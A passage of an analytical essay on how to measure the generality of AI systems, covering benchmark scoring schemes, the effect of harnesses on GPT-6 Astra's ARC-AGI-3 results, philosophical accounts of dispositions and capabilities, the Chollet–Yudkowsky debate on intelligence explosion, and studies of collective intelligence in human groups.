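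A system's generality level also depends on how tasks are divided into domains. Waymo's car gets a G.2 because driving is a bundle of tasks, but a Go teacher might say that Go is also a bundle of tasks, including openings, fights and endgames. At G.4, the result depends on the number of domains counted. Suppose a model masters language, law, medicine and programming, but not vision or music. It has then mastered four of six domains, a majority. Someone who regards language, law and medicine as a single domain of verbal knowledge would count two of four, which is not a majority.

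### Breadth at each level of difficulty

José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist who works on AI evaluation, separates generality from ability by sorting tasks according to difficulty. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) explains one measure of generality, based on how much a system's results vary from problem to problem at each level of difficulty. The less they vary, the more general the system.

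Suppose a test covers ten subjects, with an easy, a medium and a hard problem in each. One system solves all ten easy problems and five of the medium ones. Another solves all three problems in five subjects and none in the rest. Both solve 15 out of 30, so they have the same average score. But the first is more general, because its results vary only among the medium problems, while the second is a specialist whose results vary at every level of difficulty.

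A system that solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it is perfectly general by this measure, wherever the limit is. One that can do everything up to level 5 is more able than one that stops at level 2, but equally general. A system that fails every problem has no variation either, so the generality score means little without a measure of ability.

All this requires a scale of difficulty that works for machines. Test designers usually call a question hard if many people get it wrong, but multiplying two twelve-digit numbers is hard for people and trivial for a calculator. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (Hernández-Orallo, 2018) defines difficulty as the logarithm of the number of computing steps needed to find an acceptable way of doing the task, including the steps spent trying and checking other ways. This definition doesn't refer to any population.

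His example is choosing between two quantities, a task that researchers have given to bears, pigeons, salamanders, elephants and other animals. He describes a dolphin in Florida that earned a reward for choosing the board with fewer dots. A simple program can do this perfectly, so it should be possible to work out how hard the task is without counting how many dolphins fail.

The word "acceptable" matters in this definition because a task's difficulty is undefined until someone sets a tolerance. For example, finding a delivery route within 10% of the shortest is much easier than finding the shortest. Hernández-Orallo also warns that averaging results from different tasks may make no sense, because a score for reaction time and a score for translation have no common unit. This is a problem for System A's 0.74, because averaging means treating 0.9 on one office task as worth the same as 0.9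 on another.

A later approach rates each question on several kinds of demand rather than on a single scale of difficulty. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues rated questions from 63 tasks on 18 scales for demands such as reasoning and specialist knowledge. They then estimated how much of each demand 15 language models could handle. These estimates predicted fairly well which questions a model would answer correctly, even on benchmarks that had not been used to make them.

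This is one of the few proposals to specify what a score should predict and include a test of those predictions. Someone still has to choose the 18 scales, but a poor choice would lead to poor predictions, whereas no comparable test would reveal a miscount of domains.

### Ten abilities taken from human tests

Hendrycks and colleagues borrow their list of tasks from psychology. Their ten areas, worth ten points each, come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of factor analysis and which most major intelligence tests now follow.

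| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The website of Hendrycks and colleagues lists only these two models, both older than GPT-6 Astra, which prompted the claims in September 2026 that AGI had arrived.

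Hendrycks and colleagues borrowed their list of abilities, but they still had to choose which ones to include. The psychologist Kevin McGrew, one of the paper's co-authors, had earlier listed sixteen broad human abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones and formed their ten areas from the rest. They say they want to measure the mind and not its "actuators or sensors". If they had used sixteen equally weighted areas and GPT-5 had scored zero on the extra six, its score would have been 36 instead of 57.

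Abilities within the areas are also weighted. Recognising speech is worth four points, the same as induction and twice as much as deduction. Few people would say that typing up a recording takes twice as much intelligence as working out what follows from a set of facts. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable, that their examples are specific to English, and that the total score can hide a crippling weakness. They recommend publishing the whole profile with the total.

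Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to adding up the scores because strength in mathematics then makes up for having no memory. He replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages that penalise uneven scores increasingly severely. System A's ordinary average is 0.74, but its geometric mean (the tenth root of the product of its ten scores) is 0.58, and its harmonic mean, which is stricter still, is 0.35. System B averages 0.70 on all three measures.

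Fourati combines the results across this range into a single score. On this measure, GPT-5 falls from 58 (its score in an earlier version of the data) to 24, and GPT-4 falls from 27 to 7.

GPT-5's zero for memory makes the stricter averages hard to use, because any geometric mean that includes a zero is itself zero. Fourati therefore replaces zeros with one-millionth of full marks and gets a geometric mean of 16. Using 1% of full marks instead would give about 39, and using one-trillionth would give about 4. Nobody can measure the difference between a memory score of one-millionth and one of one-trillionth, so we learn little about GPT-5 from the 16. The combined score partly shares this weakness.

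Fourati's evidence for the combined score is that versions of GPT-5 scored 10 to 18% on the second set of ARC puzzles, which is closer to 24 than to 58. But there's no reason why percentages from two unrelated tests should match, and a harder set of puzzles would have favoured an even stricter average.

### Measuring generality instead of intelligence

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) want evaluators to stop asking how intelligent a model is and measure only how general it is. They identify three assumptions behind the usual tests of intelligence.

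- **Generality.** AI systems should do well at a broad range of tasks.
- **Stability.** A fixed set of tasks can represent what matters.
- **Realism.** Intelligence is a real property, and it explains why a system succeeds.

They keep generality and reject the other two. As evidence that intelligence tests are a poor guide, they show that models rank differently on the ARC puzzles than on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. This evidence is weak because the votes are an uncertain guide too. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites research suggesting that models' LMArena rankings partly reflect adaptation to the website.

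Dhar and colleagues define a model's generality as its expected score on a task drawn at random from an environment *Q*, which is a set of tasks with a probability for each. They argue that this definition requires neither of the other assumptions, and illustrate the point with three engineers who build robots for handball, badminton and polo. The first trains a robot for all three sports and succeeds. The second assumes that only handball and badminton matter, so that robot fails at polo. The third looks for an "athletic intelligence" that underlies all three sports, but no such quality can meet the sports' conflicting demands.

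The third engineer fails only because the story is written that way. Under the formal definition, the hidden property can be any list of numbers that determines the scores, so a list of the robot's three scores would qualify. An example can't refute realism in this sense, because it is too easy to satisfy. The story does support the more modest claim that people can measure breadth without first deciding what explains it.

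They next argue that an average isn't enough, because two models can have the same average even if one fails only trivial tasks and the other only the hardest. They therefore give a second definition, adapted from Hernández-Orallo, in which generality is 1 divided by the spread of a model's successes across levels of difficulty. As printed, the formula gives 1.22 for a model that solves everything up to difficulty 2 and 0.31 for one that solves everything up to difficulty 5, so, strangely, a model becomes less general by learning to do harder tasks. Under the 2018 measure, the two models would be equally general.

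The main formal claim is that testing a model on *n* independent tasks, rather than one, reduces the error in estimating its average success rate by a factor of about √*n*. Suppose a model's success rate varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 0.3. An evaluator who tries one random task will typically miss the model's true average by about 0.3. With 25 tasks, the typical error falls by a factor of five, to about 0.06.

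Dhar and colleagues are wrong that the error also keeps shrinking as the number of questions per task grows. An earlier line of their proof includes an error term that depends only on the number of tasks. Even with a million questions on each of the 25 tasks, the error would stay at about 0.06, because the evaluator would know a great deal about those tasks and nothing about the others. Adding a new kind of task therefore improves a test of generality more than adding another thousand questions of an existing kind.

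### Who chooses the tasks?

The √*n* result assumes that evaluators draw tasks at random from *Q*, but nobody has a list of all the tasks in the world, so in practice people choose them. Raji, Bender and colleagues made this objection in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021). The title refers to a Sesame Street book about a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the world, and they argue that well-known benchmarks are similar. ImageNet is a particular collection of labelled photographs and GLUE a particular set of language exercises, yet researchers have treated high scores on them as progress towards general abilities.

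Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues (2016) argue in *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory* that a larger set of tests wouldn't solve the problem of assessing generality. Any standard set will become obsolete as AI improves, and until then it will reward systems for specialising in the tests, which they call "the very antithesis of AGI".

Thórisson and colleagues compare AI with aircraft design. An engineer who tests a plane in a stronger wind knows what has changed and by how much, whereas an AI researcher who replaces one task with another has no comparable way to say how different the two are. They want a theory that describes tasks by measurable features, such as the time and energy they take, so that researchers could compare systems that had done different tasks. They only sketched such a theory, and only for physical tasks.

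Another way to avoid choosing tasks is to have a computer generate them. The AGI Society lists one such test, by Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe, which uses automatically generated environments. But someone has to write the generator. Thórisson and colleagues also complain that nearly random tasks are too abstract to relate easily to anything in the real world.

Even well-chosen tasks leave the problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. Invalid questions reduce it, and Stanford HAI reports a review that found them in widely used benchmarks, at rates from 2% in one mathematics test to 42% in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. If 42% of the questions are invalid, a model that scores above 58% must be getting credit for some of them. It may have guessed what the question writer had in mind, or seen the answers in training.

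Evaluators are also often careless about statistics. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 16% used statistical tests to compare models.

A test without faulty questions can still measure the wrong thing. Recht told Science News in 2025 that there was nothing general about Chollet's original ARC puzzles, which he called "so specific and weird". Hernández-Orallo suggested that they might mainly test whether a model can make out the pictures, since earlier language models had solved similar puzzles when someone described the grids in words. If so, a jump in the score could reflect better image recognition rather than better reasoning.

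The ten-area test has a different weakness. Aguilera Briones rates its foundations highly because it draws on a century of work on human tests, but that work may not apply to AI systems. GPT-4, for example, got full marks for holding text in working memory and zero for on-the-spot reasoning. In people, these two abilities are closely related, which is partly why psychologists test memory with lists of digits. A language model's input still contains the list when it answers, so it may be able to repeat the digits without using any ability that would also help it reason.

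Hendrycks and colleagues deal with some of these problems by specifying tasks instead of a fixed set of questions. Evaluators can reword a question or write a new one, which makes it harder for a company to train its model on the answers. But different evaluators may give the same model different scores, so readers have to decide whose judgement they trust.

### Success on tasks nobody chose in advance

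A defender of the system view can accept all of this and still deny that generality is relative. They can argue that the objections concern tests, which have to consist of particular tasks, and that the choice of tasks affects a system's results but not how general the system is.

The defender's best evidence is success on tasks that nobody had in mind when building the system. If a developer knows the test in advance, a high score may only show that the developer prepared for it. If strangers choose the tasks after the model is finished, and don't choose them to suit it, the developer can't have fitted the model to those tasks. If the model then does well, and another model given the same tasks, time and tools does badly, some difference between the models must explain the result.

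Such evidence can be strong. If a model can do less than 95% of the tasks in some large pool, the chance that it will succeed at all 59 tasks in a random sample is below 5%. An examiner who sees 59 successes therefore has good reason to think that the model can do nearly everything in the pool, including thousands of untested tasks.

GPT-6 Astra's results on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 are evidence of this kind, though people designed the games. ARC Prize found that Astra wrote notes on how each game worked and built its own tools while playing. A store of ready-made answers wouldn't explain this, and whatever does explain it was presumably in the system before the games began.

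Someone who holds the context view will point out that the 59 tasks still came from a pool. If office workers supplied them, they are probably things that people do at a desk and can describe in writing, and success on them is no evidence that the system can repair a roof or calm a frightened child. The examiner can broaden the conclusion by adding tasks from roofers and nurses, but it will never cover tasks unlike any in the pool.

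Testing on more tasks wouldn't settle whether System A or System B is more general either. Strangers could supply a thousand new tasks, and A might do very well on 800 and fail the rest, while B did fairly well on all of them. The examiner would then have excellent evidence about what each system can do, but which one is more general would still depend on the level of performance required. A system has its abilities whether or not anyone tests them, but whether they make it general depends on which tasks people care about and how well they need them done.

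## Does a capability belong to the model or to the model in its setup?

GPT-6 Astra's success at unfamiliar games is some of the best evidence that an AI system can handle tasks nobody prepared it for. But the model scored 62.7% on those games with one harness (the software around the model) and 99.9% with another. Since changing the harness made that much difference, it isn't obvious that the ability is the model's own.

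### What the games ask of a player

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small puzzle games with no instructions or stated goal. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click a cell. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, explains that the designers left out words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". Players need only basic ideas, for example that objects persist and can bump into each other.

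The designers also made the private games, which count towards official scores, different from the 25 public ones. They had found signs that models had been trained on earlier versions of the test. When they gave Google's Gemini 3 some of the older puzzles as grids of numbers, its reasoning matched each number to the correct colour, although the prompt didn't contain the colour code.

A machine's score depends on how many moves it needs compared with people who are also new to the game. If the human baseline for a level is 10 moves, a machine that takes 20 gets (10/20)², or 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, a machine that matches the baseline on the first three and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%.

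ARC Prize says that humans can solve all the games, by which it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. But OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

A high score is therefore good evidence that a system can quickly figure out how a small, unfamiliar world works and what to aim for in it. ARC Prize cautions that the games follow fixed rules and have definite endings, unlike many real-world problems.

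### One model, twelve scores

With the standard harness, Astra loses its private reasoning after each move and keeps only the notes it wrote. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, keeps that reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it gets too long.

ARC Prize ran Astra with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

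| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline figures come from different effort levels. At low effort, the gap between the harnesses is 80 points. Effort makes a large difference with the standard harness but almost none with the adapter, which was also cheaper at every level.

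Astra's lower scores seem to come mostly from games it didn't finish. ARC Prize counted 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved with both harnesses. If the tests covered all 80 public and semi-private games at all six effort levels, there were 480 combinations, and Astra must have solved nearly all of them with the adapter.

OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On the public games, Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness. It scored 38.3%, while producing about a sixth as much text, when OpenAI retained its reasoning and condensed its history. The official harness at that time discarded the reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest part of the record once the total passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra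 later showed an effect in the same direction.

Even the ranking of two models can depend on the harness. In ARC Prize's *Results*, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 97.72%. On the standard harness, Fable leads with 79% to Astra's 70.3%, according to two November 2026 posts by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

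Comparing scores from different harnesses also exaggerates progress. ARC Prize's table lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July, measured with the official harness of the time, and 99.95% for GPT-6 in September, a rise of 92 points. With Astra's standard-harness score instead, the rise is 55 points, which is still very large.

### "A harness, not the model"

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes these results to the harness. At the launch, OpenAI gave the model all the credit, announcing that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score".

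It is misleading to credit Astra's 99.9% to the model alone or to the harness alone. Sol scored only 38.3% on the easier public games with its reasoning retained, while Astra scored 99.9% on harder games in a similar setup, so the harness can't explain Astra's success by itself. The model can't explain the difference between 62.7% and 99.9% either, because Astra got both scores. The 99.9% depends on the model and the harness in combination, so it can't be divided into a share due to each.

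The 62.7% score also depends on software outside the model. A trained language model is a mathematical function that takes in a list of word fragments and rates every fragment that could come next. Other software has to split the text into fragments, choose one of the candidates, and repeat until there is an answer. Without that software, the model can't make a single move in a game. The standard harness adds less to the model than the adapter does, but every result requires some added software.

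### Keys and glasses

Philosophers use the word "disposition" for a thing's tendency or power to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances. A sugar cube, for example, is disposed to dissolve in water even if it is never put in water.

An intrinsic disposition depends only on the thing that has it, so an exact duplicate would have it too, in any surroundings. Many philosophers assumed that all dispositions were like this. In 2003 Jennifer McKitrick argued that some are extrinsic, meaning that a thing can lose them when only its surroundings change. For example, a key that can open a certain door loses that power if a locksmith replaces the lock, even though the key itself has not changed.

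The key still has a different power, the power to open any lock with pins of a certain pattern. That power is intrinsic, so the key would have it even if someone destroyed the only lock of that kind.

The claim that Astra, as it is now running, can finish nearly all the games is easy to confuse with the claim that it can do so *if* a harness keeps its reasoning. The first can become false when someone switches harnesses, so it describes an extrinsic disposition. The second is true of Astra even while it is failing with the standard harness, and it would be true of any exact copy.

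The scores alone don't determine which of these is "the capability". A glass packed in bubble wrap survives a fall but is still fragile, and philosophers say that the wrapping masks its fragility. The standard harness may likewise mask an ability that Astra has all along. Or Astra may have the ability only in combination with the adapter, as a key can open a door only if the door has a matching lock. OpenAI trains its models to work with their reasoning retained, so discarding it looks like interference, as wrapping the glass does. But the trained model doesn't store what happened three moves ago, so software that does store it contributes something the model lacks.

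### When does a model have a capability?

The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin count only the trained function as the model. They treat everything else, including prompts and tools, as background conditions, like the lighting in a room where someone is inspecting a vase. On their account, a model can do a task if, under at least some background conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries.

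A model is "trying" to do a task here if its output is best explained as directed at that task. This doesn't require a wish or an intention. One way to check is to change the input in ways that matter for the task and in ways that don't. If a model is adding 23 and 34, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, and stay the same when "+" becomes "plus". A model following an instruction to always say "57" will get 23 + 34 right, but it fails the first check because it still says "57" for 24 + 34.

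Without this condition, a model could get credit for a task its harness did entirely. ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying the moves of human players. Any model would get the same score inside it. But the harness would replay the same moves even if someone rearranged a level, so the score is no evidence that the model can play.

Astra's behaviour does seem to be directed at the games, since its notes were about the specific game it was playing. In a separate run, ARC Prize let Astra write and execute code while it played a maze game with guards and patrols. Astra first wrote a navigation program, then added one for combat and another for the patrols, and checked their predictions against what happened. By Harding and Sharadin's standard, the adapter result is good evidence that Astra has the ability, and the 62.7% mainly reflects how poorly one setup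 brings it out.

Their account also gives a reason to doubt that models are compared most fairly when they all use the same harness. When OpenAI published its July results, ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, The Decoder reports. Harding and Sharadin would instead give each model the conditions in which it does best, as long as the model itself is still doing the task. Giving every tailor right-handed scissors would make left-handed tailors look less skilled than they are. The reversed order of Fable and GPT-6.2 Astra may be a similar effect. ARC Prize now reports and labels both kinds of result because it thinks they answer different questions.

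The account is weakest on tools. With a calculator, a model can reliably multiply twelve-digit numbers, and its output is directed at multiplying them. It therefore tries and succeeds under some background conditions, so the account seems to imply that the model can multiply such numbers, although most of us would say that the calculator did the multiplying. Harding and Sharadin do say that complicated software around a model can amount to a new model. But then whether the model itself has a capability depends heavily on where the model ends, which they regard as largely a matter of convention.

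### Does changing performance put generality outside the model?

Astra's generality could be in Astra even though its performance depends on its setup, though someone who holds the context view might argue otherwise. A glass is fragile because of its own structure, even though it breaks only when something strikes it hard enough. Every disposition shows itself in some conditions and not in others, so if that were enough to make a disposition extrinsic, none would be intrinsic.

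The context view needs a case like the key, in which one of two exact copies of a model is general and the other is not, because their surroundings differ. Such cases are easy to find if "general" describes what a model can do as currently installed, but much harder to find if it describes what the model would do in a specified setup.

But on the system view, generality can't be the sum of everything a model could do in any setup. A model might be able to do a hundred tasks, each with a different harness that an engineer built for that task. By Harding and Sharadin's standard it may have a hundred capabilities, but few people would call it general, because it needs an engineer's help with every new task. A general model should be able to do most of the hundred in a single setup.

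Researchers at Duke University built a harness that let a model run code to search the record of its earlier moves. They had access to only three of the public games while building it. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that on a variant of another game, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On yet another game, Opus scored 0% both with and without the harness. So the harness brought out an ability to play some unfamiliar games, but not unfamiliar games in general.

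Astra's result is better evidence of breadth, because one setup worked across 55 semi-private games and the adapter wasn't made for them. Chollet objects to harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but accepts general-purpose settings available to every customer, according to the technology site Noqta.

A purpose-built system can do well too. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs won ARC Prize's 2026 competition on these games with 72.56%. According to ARC Prize, the team's entry for a mid-year prize used a small open-source language model that treated each game as a coding problem. The winning score is higher than Astra's on the standard harness, although the competition uses a different set of private games. It is still weaker evidence about generality, because Tufa Labs built its system to play this kind of game.

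### Can a property that covers many situations be intrinsic?

*ARC-AGI-3* describes general intelligence as the ability to deal with problems a system was not specifically built or trained for. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines even a single capability as a consistent pattern of behaviour across groups of similar test conditions, and warns that one failure may only reflect an ambiguous question or an error in reading the answer. On that definition, generality would be a pattern across a much wider range of conditions. It may seem odd to say that such a property is in the model when its description refers to so many things outside the model.

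A property can be described in terms of outside things without depending on them. Calling a watch waterproof to 50 metres mentions water, but an exact duplicate of the watch would be waterproof to 50 metres even on a planet with no water. Similarly, suppose a model would succeed at 90% of a fixed list of 1,000 tasks, given a specified harness and an hour for each. Every exact copy of the model has this property, including one stored on a disk and never run.

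A thing can lose a property without changing if the range the property covers depends on the world. A watch that is waterproof enough for every dive a certain club makes can lose that property when the club starts to dive deeper. Similarly, an unchanged model could stop meeting OpenAI's economic definition of AGI if the economy came to value other work. The ten-area definition of Hendrycks and colleagues is closer to a watch rated to a fixed depth, at least if the tasks and the standard for a well-educated adult stay the same.

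So a model's generality can be relative without being extrinsic. The context view is right that a model can be general only relative to specified tasks, a level of performance and a setup, just as a watch can be waterproof only to a particular depth. But once someone has specified these, the model can have the resulting property in itself, much as the system view holds.

### Where does the system end?

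A defender of the system view could reply that the system includes more than the trained model. Burnell and colleagues, for example, measure a system together with its built-in tools. If the system is Astra plus the adapter, then it scored 99.9%, and switching to the standard harness means testing a different system.

This reply is too easy to make, because any extrinsic disposition becomes intrinsic if we include enough of the surroundings in the thing that has it. A key and its lock together have an intrinsic power to open and close a door, and someone who can't swim can cross a lake if we count the boat as part of the person. Anyone who makes this reply therefore needs a reason for including the harness other than the higher score.

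Harding and Sharadin suggest counting a feature as part of the model if it stays the same every time people evaluate the model. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers defended a similar idea about people in 1998. They argued that a notebook could be part of the mind of a man with Alzheimer's disease if he always carried it and relied on it as other people rely on memory. By this standard, a calculator he borrowed once would not be part of his mind.

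There is a fairly good case for counting Astra's retained reasoning as part of the system by this standard, because OpenAI trains its models to use it and keeps it switched on in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. But developers can run OpenAI's models without it, as ARC Prize did.

The boundary also moves as companies build new products. *ARC-AGI-3* notes that chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning step by step, began as something outside researchers added to GPT-3. OpenAI later built the idea into its o1 model. Outsiders can't always tell where the boundary is, either. ARC Prize gives models no tools in its official runs but acknowledges that a company's model may be using its own tools behind the interface.

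Someone who counts the harness as part of the system can therefore still claim that the system has generality, but can no longer claim that the trained model has it on its own. This position agrees only partly with the context view, because a model with a memory is still one system that engineers can copy and test, and it keeps its abilities when a different person uses it.

ARC Prize attributes Astra's results in the run with code to the model and its tools together, and points out that its human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad. The company Symbolica AI went further and built a harness in which one model directs several others. The directing model assigns the work and reads the summaries that come back, but never plays the game itself. This arrangement solved all three of the first public games. If we count all of it as the system, the ability to play belongs to a group of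 models.

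## Is general intelligence a property of societies rather than of single minds?

People often divide work that none of them could do alone, much as several models share the work in Symbolica's harness. No single engineer could design and build an airliner, but a large company and its suppliers can. According to one form of the context view, such cases show that general intelligence belongs to a society, including its tools, records and institutions, and that a person or an AI model has it only as part of that society.

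### Chollet's argument

Chollet took this position in his November 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical runaway process in which an AI slightly more capable than people designs a better one, which designs a better one still, and so on. Chollet thought people who expect this wrongly picture intelligence as a "brain in jar" that someone could improve without changing anything around it. His argument has five main steps.

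1. No method of solving problems beats chance across all possible problems, so intelligence exists only in relation to particular problems.
2. Every intelligent system we know of is specialised. An octopus is good at being an octopus, and a human at being human.
3. A brain needs the right body and upbringing. A human brain in an octopus's body might die within days, and children who grow up without human contact can't acquire language later.
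4. Most human ability is stored outside the brain, in books, tools, science and other people. Someone born 10,000 years ago with an excellent brain would never have learned to read.
5. Improving one part of this system, such as a brain or a program, soon makes another part the bottleneck, so progress is steady and not explosive.

The first step adds little, because the theorem behind it covers all possible worlds, whereas ours has patterns that a learner can use. The third and fourth steps make the view social. As further evidence, Chollet pointed to people with exceptionally high IQs. He argued that if the brain were the decisive factor, they would solve problems that everyone else thought unsolvable, but that in practice they don't.

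### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, answered nine days later in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works. He argued that Chollet's arguments don't rule out an intelligence explosion, but he didn't try to prove that one will happen.

Yudkowsky began with generality, using methods for predicting coin flips. One method always gives heads a 73% chance, which is ideal for a coin with that bias and poor for most others. Another, Laplace's rule of succession, uses past flips to adapt to a coin with any bias. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it gives heads a chance of (*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2), which is 67% after 150 heads and 75 tails. A person can do this roughly and can also notice that a sequence keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, whereas Laplace's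 rule would go on giving heads a chance of about one in three. Yudkowsky concluded that, in a world with patterns like ours, some methods are more general than others, and humans are more general than octopuses in the same sense.

He thinks the cases of children who grew up without human contact are weaker evidence than Chollet supposes. Human children have nearly always had other people around them, so human brains had no need to evolve the ability to develop without them. The visual part of the brain likewise needs light early in life to develop properly, but that doesn't mean the ability to see is in the light.

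As for people with high IQs, Yudkowsky replies that all human brains are very similar, so differences between people reveal little about what a brain 100 times larger could do. The cleverest chimpanzees can't build rockets, but it doesn't follow that humans can't.

His best evidence against the fourth step is AlphaGo Zero, a later version of DeepMind's Go program. People had built up their knowledge of Go over many generations. AlphaGo Zero started with the rules and no human games, played against itself, and surpassed that knowledge in three days. But Go is unusually easy to learn this way, because a computer can simulate it perfectly and every game has a clear result. A program can't learn chemistry by playing against itself, because it needs to find out how real molecules behave.

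Yudkowsky also mentions a game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of chess players, who discussed their moves on an online forum and were led by four chess masters. He takes this as evidence that human brains don't combine very efficiently. But the game is poor evidence about minds without a culture, because Kasparov had also studied what earlier players discovered.

Chollet and Yudkowsky disagree most clearly about bottlenecks. If AI researchers spend half their time thinking and half waiting for experiments, even infinitely fast thinking would only double the rate of progress. Yudkowsky suggests that if researchers' brains ran 1,000 times faster, progress might be 50 times faster, partly because they would choose quicker experiments. This would require faster thinking to speed up about 98% of the work. Neither he nor Chollet measured that share.

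They disagree less about whether intelligence must belong to an individual. Yudkowsky says it matters little whether a machine consists of one agent or a hundred, as long as it pursues goals coherently. So he could accept that a group is intelligent, and would object only to the conclusion that its members can't be intelligent.

### How a ship finds its position

The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins gave a detailed example of a group's intelligence in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), a study of navigation on a US Navy ship. Near land, the crew has to work out the ship's position every few minutes. Sailors on each side of the ship point a sight at landmarks, such as a lighthouse, and report the direction of each one by telephone to a sailor who writes it in a log. Another sailor, the plotter, draws a line on the chart through each landmark in the direction reported. The ship is on every line,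 so its position is where the lines cross.

Two lines are enough to give a position, and a third provides a check. If a sailor misreads the direction of a lighthouse three nautical miles away by one degree, the line shifts by about 97 metres at the ship. The three lines then form a small triangle instead of meeting at a point, so the plotter can see that something is wrong.

The sailors at the sights measure directions, and the plotter uses them to work out where the ship is. The chart also contains the work of surveyors who may have died long ago. Hutchins called this **distributed cognition**, because the team and its instruments together carry out a calculation that no member carries out alone. But far from land, where there is more time between fixes, one sailor can do the whole job with the same kinds of tools. Near land, a team is needed mainly because one person wouldn't have time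 to do it all.

Distributed cognition differs from Clark and Chalmers's claim that a notebook can be part of one man's mind, though the two ideas are easy to confuse. In the notebook example, the memory still belongs to the man, and if he loses the notebook, he has forgotten something. In Hutchins's example, knowledge of the ship's position depends on a process involving several people. The navy can replace each of them with another trained sailor, and the crew will still be able to navigate. Clark and Chalmers extend the individual mind to include the notebook, which helps defenders of the system view who want to count a model's tools as part of the model. Only Hutchins's example suggests that a cognitive ability can belong to a group.

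### Do groups have a general factor?

A team that navigates well may be bad at other tasks. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) gave groups the equivalent of an IQ test to find out whether some do better than others across many kinds of task. In their first study, 40 groups of three people spent up to five hours on tasks including solving visual puzzles, thinking of ideas, making moral judgements and planning a shopping trip. The second study used 152 groups of two to five people, bringing the total to 699 participants.

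Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others. The first factor accounted for 43% of the variance in the first study and 44% in the second, about as much as *g* does for individuals. But the average correlation between tasks in the first study was only 0.28. Five tasks that all correlated at that level would give a first component with 42% of the variance, compared with 20% for five unrelated tasks.

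More surprisingly, the group factor was only weakly related to the members' individual intelligence. The table shows its correlations with several features of the groups.

| Feature of the group | Correlation with the group factor |
|---|---|
| How unevenly members took turns to speak | −0.41 |
| Members' average skill at reading emotions from photographs of eyes | 0.26 |
| Proportion of women | 0.23 |
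| Highest IQ in the group | 0.19 |
| Average IQ | 0.15 |

The factor also predicted performance on a further task. In the first study, groups with higher scores did better at draughts against a computer (a correlation of 0.52), whereas their members' average IQ was not a significant predictor. In the second study, the task was to design a building. IQ correlated with results at 0.33 for 63 people who worked alone, and average IQ correlated with results at 0.18 for groups. Woolley and colleagues treat this as a contrast, but with samples of this size, the difference could easily be due to chance.

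Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta tried to replicate the result in 2017 in three studies with 312 people. They found a strong general factor in groups, which accounted for about half the variance in one of the studies. But individual IQ explained around 80% of the differences between groups, so they saw no need to assume a separate group ability. Turn-taking, reading emotions and the proportion of women had no significant effect.

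The largest analysis, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), supports the original team. It combined 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong evidence for a general factor. How well the members worked together was the best predictor of this factor, about twice as strong as their individual skill. Woolley worked on the analysis, and Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024) object in *High-performing teams* that all 22 studies were the team's own.

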